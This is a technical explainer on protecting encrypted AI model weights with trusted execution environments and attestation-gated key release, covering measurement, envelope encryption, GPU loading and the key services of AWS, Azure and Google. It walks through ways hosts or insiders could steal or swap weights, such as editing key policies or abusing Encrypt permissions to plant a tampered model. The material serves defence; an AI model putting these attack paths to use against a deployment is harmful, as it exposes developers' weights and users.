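# Attestation-Gated Key Release and Secret Management for Encrypted Model Weights

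## What attestation-gated key release does

Attestation-gated key release is a method for running an encrypted AI model, small or large, on a computer that somebody else controls. The developer stores and ships the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, only in encrypted form. A key service releases the decryption key only to a machine that has proved which hardware and software it runs, using a statement signed in hardware. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, lists the method among its reference use cases. This Internet Engineering Task Force document defines the vocabulary for such proofs. In its example, a manufacturer sells devices containing a machine-learning model, wants to hide the model even from the customers, and releases the key only when a protected part of the device passes a remote check.

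Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security company and an AI developer, lists cloud data centres, edge sites close to users, and customers' own premises as places where a developer may want to run a model without sharing it with the host. Ordinary encryption protects the weights in transit and on disk, but inference is arithmetic on the weights, so the processor needs them unencrypted. Homomorphic encryption would allow arithmetic on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it not yet usable at the scale and speed that inference needs. The machine must therefore have the key. On a conventional server, the people who administer the machine can read its memory, so once it has the key, the encryption protects the weights from everyone except the operator.

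Cloud companies answer this worry with background checks, access audits and network segmentation. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer from the company Confidential.ai, points out that these controls are administrative and do not change the operator's technical access. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes the distrust as mutual. The host cannot assume that the developer's software is harmless, and customers fear for the data they send to the model.

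### A machine its operator cannot read

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated environment designed to stop the host's operator and operating system from reading or changing its memory. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) calls for some assurance that outsiders cannot view or alter data in use or alter the running code. Keeping the code secret is optional, and the host can normally read the program's image because it starts the program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the image must not contain any of the developer's secrets, since anyone could recover them by reverse engineering. The key therefore has to come from outside after the program has started.

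Earlier TEEs, most notably Intel's SGX, protected part of a single process. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, lists their limitations: programmers had to restructure their applications, memory-intensive workloads ran poorly, and GPUs lacked support. A confidential VM is a whole virtual machine that runs as a TEE, for example with AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX, and it can run an unmodified application. However, it requires trusting more code, because the TEE includes a complete guest operating system.

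On AMD's chips, a small security processor creates a separate memory key for each confidential VM, and the memory controller encrypts the VM's data as it leaves the chip. The hypervisor, the host software that runs virtual machines, still decides when the VM runs and can shut it down at any time, but it gets only ciphertext if it reads the VM's private memory. Weights usually have to move to a GPU, so the protection and attestation must cover the GPU too.

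### Evidence, verifier and relying party

A dishonest host could start an ordinary virtual machine and claim that it is a confidential one. Attestation is the procedure by which a machine proves to a remote party what hardware and software it runs. The machine produces evidence, a hardware-signed statement that vendors also call a report or quote. The central item in it is the measurement, a cryptographic hash of software or configuration. On SEV-SNP the security processor builds the measurement up one memory page at a time while it loads the VM. For an ordinary page *i*, in slightly simplified form:

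dᵢ = SHA-384(dᵢ₋₁, SHA-384(pageᵢ), addressᵢ, typeᵢ, permissionsᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the running digest after page *i*, and SHA-384 is a standard hash function. Each digest feeds into the next, so the final value changes if a single byte changes or if the same code is loaded at another address or in another order. A developer who can rebuild the image byte for byte can compute the correct value in advance, and this approved measurement is called the reference value.

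RFC 9334 defines several roles. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence. The verifier is the service that checks the evidence and turns it into claims, which are checkable statements such as "debug mode is off". To do this, it needs the reference values and the chip maker's certificate for the signing key. The relying party, here the key service, acts on the verifier's result. The verifier and the relying party each apply their own policy, and different administrators may write the two policies. The key service may therefore release a key to the wrong software, even if its own policy is correct, because the verifier's administrator approved that software.

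Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to route the messages. In the passport model, the machine sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result, and shows that result to the key service. In the background-check model, the machine sends its evidence to the key service, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for an answer. With the passport model, the key service doesn't have to call the verifier, and the machine can present the same result to several relying parties. However, a reused result describes the machine as it was some time ago.

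One organisation can play both roles, or a developer can bring in an outside verifier. The model developer Cohere does the latter for its encrypted hosting product. Its *Confidential Computing Primer* names Intel Trust Authority as the verifier and calls it independent. It is independent of the cloud operator, but Intel also makes one of the kinds of TEE that Cohere mentions.

### What evidence proves

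According to Asad and colleagues, a valid SEV-SNP report establishes that genuine AMD hardware signed it, because the signing key chains up to AMD's root certificate. It also establishes the trusted computing base (TCB) version, which is the set of security version numbers for the firmware and microcode that the TEE's protection depends on, so a verifier can reject machines with known vulnerabilities. The report also shows which bytes the VM started from and includes report data, a field that the attested software fills in.

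Key release depends on the 64-byte report data field in AMD's attestation report. The software can put the hash of a newly generated public key there, which ties that key to the attested machine. It can also include a nonce, a single-use value that the verifier has just sent. An attacker who replays old evidence then fails the check because that evidence contains the wrong nonce.

A valid report does not establish that the software is secure. A backdoored image has a measurement like any other, and a bug in the guest's kernel is as exploitable inside a TEE as elsewhere. Someone has to audit the image before its measurement becomes a reference value, and the quality of that audit limits how much assurance the report can provide.

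The measurement also stops at launch. In a typical SEV-SNP start, it covers the firmware, kernel, initial ramdisk, kernel command line and initial processor state. It does not cover disks that the VM mounts later or code that it downloads, so the measured software has to check those itself. If an attacker breaks into the VM after it has received the key, the original evidence still passes every test. Repeating attestation while the workload runs might narrow this gap, but this approach is still at an early stage. MITRE's *CRAF Annex C Threat Model* (2026), a public review draft on continuous remote attestation, leaves empirical validation of its listed countermeasures to future work.

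A machine can also be genuine without being authorised to receive the key. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make. The problem is more serious for model weights, because anyone can buy an AMD server, start a copy of the developer's approved image on it and obtain valid evidence with the correct measurement. A key service that checks nothing else will send the key to a machine in a stranger's building. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) criticises current evidence for omitting who operates the machine, which leaves users unable to judge the risk of physical attack. A partial remedy is to accept only particular devices, which Birkholz and colleagues discuss for cases where physical possession matters. AMD's reports can include a chip identifier,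 which a key service can check against a list of approved devices.

### The arrangement in five steps

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a symmetric data key, stores the ciphertext wherever it is convenient, and places the data key under the control of a key service (in practice a second key usually encrypts the data key).
2. The host starts the approved software image as a confidential VM, and the hardware measures the image as it loads.
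3. The software inside the VM generates a fresh key pair. It puts a hash of the public key and the nonce into the report data and asks the hardware for signed evidence.
4. The verifier checks the signature, the TCB version and the measurement. The key service compares the resulting claims with its release policy, the rule that states which claims the evidence must carry before it releases a key.
5. If the claims satisfy the policy, the key service encrypts the data key to the VM's public key and sends it. The VM, which alone has the private half, recovers the data key and decrypts the weights in protected memory.

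The host relays all of this traffic. It can drop a message, but it cannot open the one that contains the key.

### Why a credential alone is weaker

Without attestation, a key service relies on credentials and answers requests that carry a valid token or come from an account with the right role. This already improves on a key file. Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that decryption then depends on having authorisation instead of knowing the key, and the developer can log each use and withdraw the authorisation later.

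Still, a credential shows only that the requester has it. Unless another rule prevents it, a thief can use a stolen credential from a laptop as easily as the inference server can. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list several ways an adversary could get one, including a leaked API token, a compromised workstation, social engineering and a recruited insider.

If the key service checks only a server's role, an attacker can get the key without stealing credentials. Suppose a host administrator replaces the approved image with one that serves the model normally but also writes the weights to a disk. The new software inherits the server's role, so the key service still releases the key. With attestation, the new image produces a different measurement and the request fails. To get the key, the attacker now has to defeat the TEE, find a flaw in the approved software, or change the release rule.

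The key-release rule can be easy to change. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account at Amazon's cloud service. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, identifies the key that protects them, edits the key's policy to grant access, and decrypts everything without using a TEE. A forgotten rule that allows requests from outside the TEE has the same effect. A developer who lets every cloud administrator edit the release policy therefore gains much less from attestation than one who limits that power to very few people.

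### Who is trusted and who is not

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the hosts, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. This includes a thief who copies a disk, a host administrator, a malicious hypervisor and a rogue insider at the cloud company. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* adds data-centre and support staff, so long as they act through normal platform controls. NVIDIA says the design does not cover the compromise of insiders who administer the verifier or the key service. It also does not cover denial of service, since the operator can always switch the machine off.

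The developer must still fully trust two parties. One is the chip maker, which is responsible for the silicon, its firmware and the root keys. Asad and colleagues describe this as exchanging trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one. The other is whoever wrote the approved code. ANSSI warns that this is often not the developer alone, because cloud providers commonly supply the firmware that boots a confidential VM and the virtual security chip that attests the later boot stages.

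Sources disagree about whether physical attacks are in scope. The Confidential Computing Consortium includes basic ones, such as listening on a memory bus or extracting memory chips while they are cold, and excludes only long and invasive work on the chip itself. Hardware vendors exclude much more. In Asad and colleagues' account of AMD's model, a device inserted on the memory bus is out of scope, and the design relies on the company that houses the machine not to try it. In a public cloud, this is usually the same company whose hypervisor the design treats as hostile. Researchers have demonstrated practical attacks of this type, some of which produce forged evidence. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* nonetheless repeats a digital-asset firm's claim that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access, which is more than the chip makers promise.

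ANSSI concludes that confidential computing is not secure enough against targeted, active attacks by a hostile administrator. It advises anyone worried about such attacks to choose a provider they trust or run their own physically protected hardware, with the TEE as an additional layer. This seems the safer view for weights that a state might try to steal. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights, as summarised by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, strongly recommends confidential computing at its two highest security levels, but only if the TEE includes protections against physical attack. Vendors exclude physical attacks from their threat models, so a developer aiming for these levels also has to secure the building.

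## How model weights are encrypted and loaded

A developer may place a 1 TB weight file (10¹² bytes) with an outside host but not want the host to be able to copy it. NVIDIA publishes a reference architecture for this situation, in which a model provider ships fully encrypted weights to a site that its customer controls. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Dell Technologies and SpaceXAI as using confidential Blackwell GPUs to protect proprietary weights in on-premises installations.

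### A data key and a wrapping key

In envelope encryption, the developer encrypts the weights file with a random 256-bit data key, then encrypts the data key with another key, called the wrapping key. The wrapped data key is small enough to store next to the ciphertext. The host can't recover the data key from the wrapped key alone, because the wrapping key normally never leaves the key management service (KMS).

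One reason for using two keys is that the weights can be too large for a key management service to encrypt directly. Amazon's service, AWS KMS, accepts at most 4 KB of plaintext per encryption request, which is enough for a 32-byte data key but not for 1 TB of weights. Envelope encryption also makes the wrapping key easy to replace, since the service only has to unwrap and rewrap those 32 bytes. If someone steals the data key, however, the developer has to re-encrypt the whole file under a new one.

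### Cutting the file into chunks

The usual cipher is AES-GCM, an authenticated encryption scheme, which means that it detects changes to the ciphertext as well as hiding the plaintext:

(C, T) = AES-GCM(K, N, A, P)

K is the data key, N is a 96-bit nonce, P is the plaintext, and A is additional data that the scheme authenticates but does not encrypt. The output is the ciphertext C and a 16-byte tag T. AES-GCM generates a pseudorandom keystream from K and N and XORs it with the plaintext, so a host that flipped one bit of the ciphertext would flip the same bit of a weight if there were no tag. Decryption checks the tag and fails if the message has been altered.

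AES-GCM numbers its 16-byte blocks with a 32-bit counter, so each message can hold at most 2³² − 2 blocks of data. Smith (2017), in *RFC Errata*, derives this limit of 2³⁶ − 32 bytes, or just under 64 GiB, from the US standard for the cipher. The 1 TB file must therefore be encrypted as at least 15 messages.

Much smaller messages work better in practice. The loader can't check a tag until it has processed the entire message, and it shouldn't use any of the plaintext before then. With chunks of 64 MB (64 million bytes), the file becomes 15,625 messages, which several processor cores can decrypt in parallel, and the tags add only 250 KB.

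A nonce must never repeat under the same key. If two chunks share a key and a nonce, they also share a keystream, and the XOR of their ciphertexts equals the XOR of their weights. In *TESSERA*, a design for protecting models on edge devices, Naskar (2026) points out that nonce reuse is particularly damaging for neural networks with many zero weights. Wherever one chunk contains zeros, the XOR is the other chunk's weights. In *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms*, Günther (2025) recommends generating nonces from a counter. For applications that can't guarantee unique nonces, he suggests AES-GCM-SIV, a variant that tolerates some reuse.

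In the example, the chunk number, from 0 to 15,624, can serve as the nonce. If the developer encrypts version 2 under the same data key and starts again from 0, the nonces repeat, and anyone who has version 1 in plaintext can compute the plaintext of version 2 for every chunk number that both versions use. Each version therefore needs its own data key. AWS's client-side encryption library gets the same effect by deriving a new key for each file from the data key and a random value. By default, it splits the file into 4 KB frames, so the tags alone would take up 3.9 GB for a 1 TB file.

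There is also a limit on the total data under one key. Günther gives this bound on an attacker's advantage in telling the ciphertext from random data:

advantage ≤ (s + q + 1)² / 2¹²⁹

where s is the number of 16-byte blocks and q the number of messages. For the 1 TB file, s is 6.25 × 10¹⁰ and the bound is about 2⁻⁵⁷. TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, aims for 2⁻⁶⁰, which would allow only about 389 GB under one key. The difference hardly matters here, since even 2⁻⁵⁷ is less than one in 10¹⁷ and the bound concerns distinguishing ciphertext from noise, which is much easier than reading weights. A developer who wants the wider margin can derive a separate key for each chunk.

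### Reordered, missing and outdated chunks

Each tag authenticates only its own chunk, so with these tags alone a host could swap two chunks, leave out the last thousand, or mix in chunks from another version without being detected.

Most of this is easy to prevent. If the loader computes each nonce from the position it is reading, a chunk from another position fails to decrypt. The developer can put the model name, the version and the total number of chunks into the additional data, so the loader can detect an incomplete file. Chunks from an older version also fail to decrypt because they use a different data key.

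A host can still present the complete previous version along with its wrapped key. Every tag is then correct, because the developer did encrypt that file. The host might prefer the old version because it has a known flaw or is easier to talk into harmful answers. To detect the switch, the loader needs a source outside the host's control that identifies the current version. The key service could send the file's expected hash with the data key, or refuse to release keys for retired versions. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), a design for benchmarking confidential models, uses a hash in a similar way. Before serving users, the TEE compares the loaded model's hash with the one recorded at its audit and aborts if they differ.

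### Files, image layers or whole disks

The developer also has to choose what to encrypt. In NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the provider ships the encrypted model files separately from a signed container image that packages the serving software. NVIDIA also lists encrypted container images as a core feature of Confidential Containers, the open-source system behind its architecture. A developer could put the weights in a layer of an encrypted image, or encrypt an entire virtual disk.

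| What the developer encrypts | What the host can still see | Where plaintext first appears |
|---|---|---|
| Weight files | File names and sizes, and the serving software | VM memory, as the loader decrypts each chunk |
| Image layers | Number and size of the layers | Inside the VM, when the guest unpacks the layer |
| Whole disk | Disk size and the pattern of reads and writes | VM memory, as the guest reads each block |

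Encrypting only the weight files suits the 1 TB model best. The developer can update the software without shipping the weights again, and the loader can discard each chunk's plaintext from VM memory once the chunk is on the GPU. An unpacked image layer has to fit in the VM's memory or on an encrypted temporary disk. Schnabl and colleagues had this problem with Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, where an image can need several times its own size in memory, so they transferred the weights after startup instead of including them in the image.

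Disk encryption hides file names and needs no change to the application. But the common Linux configuration uses AES-XTS, which has no authentication tags, so the host can restore an old copy of a disk block without the guest noticing. For a read-only disk, the developer can add a hash tree and place its root hash in the kernel command line, which the launch measurement covers.

### From image build to serving traffic

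NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the whole process in twelve steps. It uses Kubernetes, the standard software for scheduling groups of containers, called pods, across a cluster.

1. The developer builds the workload image and signs it.
2. The developer encrypts the model files and writes the release policy.
3. The supplier of the confidential-computing software and the platform operator register reference values for the guest, the runtime policy, the workload image, the GPU state and the environment.
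4. The operator prepares the cluster, including its firmware and a pool of confidential GPU machines.
5. Kubernetes assigns the pod to a suitable machine.
6. Kata Containers, software that wraps a pod in its own small VM, starts the pod as a measured confidential VM.
7. A component called the Confidential Data Hub requests the model key from the key broker.
8. The Attestation Agent gets a fresh nonce from the verifier and produces evidence about the CPU, GPU, guest, workload, runtime policy and identity.
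9. The key broker has the Attestation Service check this evidence against the reference values, the policy and supporting material from the chip makers.
10. The broker sends the key into the VM over a secure channel.
11. The workload reads the model files in protected memory.
12. The inference service begins to accept approved HTTPS requests.

The verifier rejects the evidence if, for example, it is out of date, the firmware or guest measurement is unexpected, or a security feature is off.

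Step 3 may be a security risk, since an operator who can register reference values without anyone else's approval can approve a modified image. NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* assigns the reference values to the software supplier and the key-release authority instead. This is safer, provided the developer controls the key-release authority or at least reviews every new value.

### Why the GPU needs its own evidence

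CPU evidence covers the confidential VM but not the GPU, which has its own firmware and memory. The host controls which GPU the VM gets. If it attaches one with confidential mode switched off, software that doesn't check the mode will copy the weights into memory that the host can read.

NVIDIA's GPUs therefore sign their own reports. In NVIDIA's description, the Attestation Service receives the CPU and GPU evidence together and can pass the specialised parts to the vendors' verifiers, such as NVIDIA's for the GPU. If all the evidence passes, the Attestation Agent receives a token and exchanges it for the model key. NVIDIA says this handshake typically happens once, at startup, so it does not slow individual requests.

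Valid CPU and GPU reports don't by themselves prove that the two chips are working together, since the host could forward a report from a genuine GPU in another machine. The measured software in the VM has to make that connection by sending the weights only over an encrypted session with the GPU whose report it collected.

When a model is split across several GPUs, the developer also has to trust the host to route traffic between them. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, give the usable memory of a B200 as 183 GB, so a 1 TB model needs at least six. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, examined servers with the related B300, where host software configures the switches between the GPUs. The developer can check that each GPU is in confidential mode, but the attestation evidence does not cover that software or the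 routes it sets up. Blackwell GPUs encrypt the traffic on these links, which should limit what a wrong route exposes.

### From VM memory to GPU memory

A GPU normally fetches data directly from the computer's main memory. In confidential mode it can't, because the VM's memory is closed to outside devices. The weights take a detour through a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both sides can reach:

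1. The loader decrypts a chunk with the data key, inside the VM.
2. The GPU driver, also inside the VM, encrypts it again with a session key shared with the GPU and writes the result to the bounce buffer.
3. The GPU fetches this ciphertext over the PCIe bus and decrypts it into its protected memory.

The host sees only ciphertext at each point, but the weights are plaintext in GPU memory for as long as the model runs. Yin and Wang report that access controls protect this memory but that it is not encrypted, and Verma and Drean (2026) agree in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* Asad and Grunseid's introduction, however, describes the weights as encrypted in GPU memory too.

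The detour is slow because a CPU core does the encryption. Yin and Wang measured transfers to a B300 at 55.5 GB/s in normal mode and 11.3 GB/s in confidential mode. Verma and Drean, whose company hosts models in TEEs, found that transfers from data locked in place in main memory, usually the fast path, fell to between 4 and 11 GB/s, while transfers from ordinary memory reached 15.0 GB/s. On a B200, Asad and Grunseid measured 9.64 GB/s for 64 MB pieces and 0.13 GB/s for 4 KB pieces. They also found that adding threads did not help, because each GPU's secure session uses only one core, and concluded that encryption throughput increases with more GPUs.

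### How long loading takes

NVIDIA's *Sizing and Performance* recommends that operators measure key-release latency and the time to decrypt and load the model, but gives no figures. The best published measurements are in *The Serialized Bridge*. A 59 GiB model took 287 seconds to load onto a confidential B300 with the default loader of vLLM, a popular inference engine. A loader that prepared eight GPU contexts (separate sessions with the GPU) in advance and split the work among them took 8.4 seconds.

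Both runs used confidential mode, so the 34-fold difference is between two loaders and doesn't measure the overhead of confidential mode. Each figure comes from a single run, and the faster run was warm. The times below for a 1 TB file are calculated from the measured rates and exclude fetching the file from storage.

| Operation | Measured rate | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| AES-256-GCM decryption on one core | 13.9 GB/s (Asad and Grunseid) | 72 s |
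| Copying to GPUs one after another | 10 GB/s (Asad and Grunseid) | 100 s |
| Copying to eight GPUs at once, if each keeps that rate | 80 GB/s | 12.5 s |
| vLLM's default loader | 59 GiB in 287 s (Yin and Wang) | about 75 min |
| Loader with prepared contexts | 59 GiB in 8.4 s (Yin and Wang) | about 2 min |

Decrypting the stored file therefore adds little more than a minute on one core, and less on several, because the chunks can be decrypted independently. The choice of loader affects loading time much more.

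### Encrypting directly to an attested key

A developer can also avoid using a key service. In the preparation protocol of *Attestable Audits*, the model's owner checks the TEE and encrypts the weights directly to it. The protocol uses a key encapsulation mechanism, which takes a public key and produces a random symmetric key k and a ciphertext c. Only the holder of the private key can recover k from c.

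1. The TEE starts from an approved image, generates a key pair (pk, sk) and publishes evidence that contains pk.
2. The owner checks the signature and compares the measurement with those of trusted images.
3. The owner computes (k, c) = Encapsulate(pk), encrypts the model M under k and sends the TEE both c and the encrypted model.
4. The TEE recovers k with sk and decrypts M.

In the full protocol, the TEE then quantises the model (stores its weights at lower precision) and attests the hashes of both versions so that others can link them. It encrypts the quantised model under k and returns it to the owner. The published pseudocode uses c for this encryption, but the accompanying text gives the key as k, which must be right because c is sent over the open network.

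Schnabl and colleagues tested their design on Nitro Enclaves with a quantised 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Copying a model into the enclave took two minutes or less. They leave out replay prevention and key rotation, which they say a real deployment needs. Their prototype uses AES-GCM, so the owner of a 1 TB model would also have to encrypt it in chunks.

This variant removes a service that could be compromised or misconfigured, but the owner has to be available to check the evidence each time a TEE starts. Only one TEE can decrypt the file, and its private key disappears when it shuts down, so each restart would mean sending 1 TB again, which takes over 13 minutes on a 10 Gbit/s line. The owner can avoid this by leaving one encrypted copy with the host and encrypting only the 32-byte data key to each newly attested public key.

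## Cloud key services that check attestation

Amazon, Microsoft and Google each run a key service that can give a data key to a newly attested machine without the model's owner being present. The owner writes the release policy once, and the service applies it every time a machine starts. Suppose a developer keeps a 1 TB encrypted model in cloud storage, with the wrapped data key beside it, and rents an inference server from the same company. The server must recover the 32-byte data key before it can decrypt the model. The three companies differ in how they check the server and what they send back to it.

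### AWS: evidence inside the request

AWS KMS accepts evidence from two kinds of machine. One is a Nitro Enclave, an isolated virtual machine that a customer splits off from a rented server, known as the parent instance. The other is a whole rented server, through EC2 instance attestation, a feature AWS announced in September 2025 (AWS, 2025). The feature uses NitroTPM, a virtual security chip, and a machine image built so that its measurements are known in advance.

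An enclave gets its data key as follows:

1. The software in the enclave generates a key pair and obtains a signed attestation document that contains the public key.
2. It calls the KMS operation Decrypt with the wrapped data key. In a parameter named Recipient, it includes the attestation document and the encryption algorithm for the reply.
3. KMS checks the document's signature and compares its measurements with the conditions in the wrapping key's policy.
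4. KMS unwraps the data key and encrypts it to the public key from the document.
5. The enclave decrypts the reply with its private key.

When a request includes an attestation document, AWS leaves the usual plaintext field in its reply empty and returns the encrypted data key in a field called CiphertextForRecipient. The encryption matters because the reply reaches the enclave through a proxy on the parent instance, which the enclave is supposed to distrust.

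KMS is both verifier and relying party here, so there is no intermediate token. The enclave also needs ordinary credentials from IAM, AWS's access-control system, and attestation is an additional condition on their use. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, reports that KMS rejects attestation documents more than five minutes old. Before a document expires, a host that has seen it can attach it to its own requests, because nothing ties the document to the rest of the request and KMS ignores the document's nonce field. The host can't read the replies, but it could feed them to the enclave to confuse it. Trail of Bits recommends that the enclave open the TLS connection to KMS itself, so that the host sees only encrypted traffic.

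### Five operations, and why Encrypt matters

AWS lists five KMS operations that accept an attestation document: Decrypt, GenerateDataKey, GenerateDataKeyPair, DeriveSharedSecret and GenerateRandom. Each normally returns a secret in plaintext, but when the request includes an attestation document, KMS encrypts the secret with the public key from that document. GenerateDataKey also returns a copy of the data key encrypted under the wrapping key, for storage next to the ciphertext.

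Encrypt is not on the list, so when an enclave calls it, KMS checks only the credentials. Encrypt returns ciphertext and reveals no secret, but someone other than the enclave may also be allowed to call it. Trail of Bits describes an attacker who can write to storage and call Encrypt on the wrapping key. With model weights, such an attacker would pick a data key, encrypt a tampered model under it, have KMS wrap the data key, and replace the stored model and wrapped key with these versions. The approved enclave would then pass attestation, unwrap the attacker's data key and find every authentication tag correct. Attestation on Decrypt therefore keeps the real weights secret but doesn't prove that the weights in storage are real.

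Permission to call GenerateDataKey has the same effect. Trail of Bits advises revoking both permissions for everyone outside the enclave after the initial setup. A developer can also build the expected hash of the weights into the measured image, which would catch the substitution even if someone forgot to revoke a permission.

Even without access to Encrypt, the host can swap one model's files for another's if the same wrapping key protects both models' data keys. To prevent this, KMS offers an encryption context, a set of labels such as the model's name and version that must be the same at encryption and decryption. This helps only if the enclave chooses the labels, because a host that controls them can swap them along with the files.

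### What an AWS policy can test

The policy is a JSON document attached to the wrapping key. Its attestation conditions compare values from the attestation document with values the developer specified. Numbered platform configuration registers (PCRs) hold the measurements. The descriptions below come from AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves*, AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* and, for PCR3 and PCR8, Trail of Bits.

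| Source of evidence | Register | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Nitro Enclave | PCR0 | Hash of the enclave image, which a policy can also test under the name ImageSha384 |
| Nitro Enclave | PCR1 | Hash of the kernel and the bootstrap process |
| Nitro Enclave | PCR3 | The parent instance's IAM role |
| Nitro Enclave | PCR8 | The certificate used to sign the image |
| NitroTPM | PCR4 | Hashes of the boot binaries |
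| NitroTPM | PCR7 | The Secure Boot policy, which determines whose signed boot binaries may run |
| NitroTPM | PCR12 | The command line passed to the boot binary |

PCR0 is the most direct test for an enclave because it ties the data key to one exact image. PCR3 helps against an attacker who starts the approved image on their own server, because that server has the wrong role.

The same PCR number means different things in the two kinds of evidence. In a NitroTPM document, PCR0 and PCR1 describe early boot code that AWS controls, and AWS keeps both values constant so that it can update the code. A rule that tested only NitroTPM's PCR0 would accept any instance. AWS tells customers to test PCR4 and PCR12 together, or PCR7 if they use Secure Boot. One hash in PCR4 can cover the whole system because the boot binary contains hashes of what it may load next.

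If a request has no attestation document, the condition fails and the policy statement containing it does not apply. However, a broader statement in the same policy can still allow the request.

None of these registers holds a GPU's attestation report, and AWS documents no KMS condition that checks one. AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* lists server types with current data-centre GPUs, including P6-B200 and P6-B300. A developer can therefore make release of the data key depend on the software that boots on such a server, but that software must do any checking of the GPU.

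AWSInsider (2024) quotes AWS as saying that its servers have no mechanism for an employee to reach data sent to a GPU. That may well be accurate, but AWS provides no evidence that would let the developer check it when the key is released.

### Azure: a token, then an exported key

In Azure, Microsoft Azure Attestation is the verifier, and Azure Key Vault holds the key and decides whether to release it. According to Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)*, secure key release is available only in the Premium version of Key Vault and in a related product, Managed HSM. Both keep keys in hardware security modules (HSMs).

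Microsoft describes the exchange for a confidential VM on AMD SEV-SNP:

1. The developer creates a key in the HSM, marks it as exportable and attaches a release policy to it.
2. The VM sends its hardware report to Azure Attestation, which checks it and returns a signed token containing the claims.
3. The VM sends this token to Key Vault, along with an access token for an account that has the "release" permission.
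4. Key Vault compares the claims with the release policy.
5. Key Vault looks through the public keys listed in the attestation token, takes the first suitable RSA key, wraps the exported key to it and returns the result.

In Microsoft's example, the exported key is an RSA private key, which is too long to encrypt directly with RSA. In the reply, a temporary AES key therefore encrypts the private key, and the VM's RSA public key encrypts the AES key. That public key's name, TpmEphemeralEncryptionKey, suggests that it belongs to the VM's virtual security chip. ANSSI warns that cloud providers commonly supply the software for such chips.

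The developer encrypts the data key with the public half of the exportable key and stores the result beside the weights. Once the VM has the private half, it can decrypt the data key by itself.

The exchange follows the passport model of RFC 9334. An Azure Attestation token is valid for eight hours, compared with five minutes for an AWS document. If someone breaks into the VM an hour after it obtained a token, the token remains valid for another seven hours, even though it describes the VM's state before the break-in.

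### How Azure release policies work

An Azure release policy is a list of alternatives, each naming a verifier and the claims that Key Vault wants from it:

release if (issuer = A₁ and conditions₁ hold) or (issuer = A₂ and conditions₂ hold) or …

The issuer is the web address of an attestation service, and Key Vault checks it against the issuer in the token. Inside each alternative, "allOf" requires every condition to hold and "anyOf" requires at least one. Each condition gives a claim's name, a comparison and a value, and it fails if the claim is missing.

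Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about which comparisons work. *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* defines seven, including "greater" and "exists", but limits the first version to "equals". Yet *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* uses "greater" to require a minimum security version for an Intel SGX enclave. With "equals" alone, a developer can't write "firmware version 8 or later" and must list each acceptable version. It would be wise to test a policy with a deliberately outdated machine before relying on "greater".

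The documents also conflict on whether Key Vault accepts other verifiers. The question-and-answer part of the Secure Key Release document says it doesn't, and the policy examples say that Key Vault releases keys only on claims from Azure Attestation. But the grammar document says that tokens from another attestation server may work if they have the expected structure and the server's certificate comes from DigiCert, a commercial certificate authority. Microsoft may not support this even if it is technically possible. A developer planning a deployment should assume that Azure Attestation is the only choice.

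A typical sample policy requires the VM to run on genuine SEV-SNP hardware and to be an "Azure-compliant" confidential VM. Any compliant VM meets both conditions, whatever model-serving software it runs, so any further restriction on who can obtain the key comes from the account's "release" permission.

A stricter release policy could test other claims in Microsoft's sample token, such as the launch measurement, whether debugging is possible, and the VM's unique identifier. But the launch measurement may cover less than a developer expects. Microsoft describes the VM's report as containing measurements of the guest firmware, which is several steps removed from the inference program. Confidential containers on Azure allow a check closer to that program. The host starts them with a policy that lists the permitted containers and their configuration. The SEV-SNP evidence includes a hash of that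 policy, and the release policy can require the hash to match an exact value.

Azure rents out confidential GPUs by pairing AMD confidential VMs with NVIDIA's H100. Microsoft says that Azure Attestation can assess the VM and Managed HSM can release the decryption keys. But neither the sample token nor any of the policy examples includes a claim about the GPU. As on AWS, the software inside the VM would have to check the GPU before requesting the key, and the release policy would have to pin that software.

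### Google: a token exchanged for a credential

Google's version centres on Confidential Space, a hardened operating-system image that runs a container inside a confidential VM. Google Cloud Attestation is the verifier. The key itself is in Cloud KMS, which works with ordinary Google credentials, so a further service has to turn the attestation result into a credential:

1. A launcher inside the VM obtains a signed token from Google Cloud Attestation and renews it every hour.
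2. The workload presents the token to a workload identity pool, Google's mechanism for letting outside identities act inside a Google Cloud project.
3. The pool evaluates an attribute condition, a true-or-false expression over the token's claims.
4. If the expression is true, the workload receives a short-lived credential.
5. The workload uses the credential to ask Cloud KMS to unwrap the data key.

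The attribute condition is the release policy here, although it isn't attached to the key. The claims available to it are the most detailed of the three. Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* includes the container image's digest and signatures, its environment variables, the command it runs, and the VM's project and zone. A condition for a confidential inference server might read:

"STABLE" ∈ support attributes, and image digest = D, and hardware = Intel TDX, and GPU mode = "ON"

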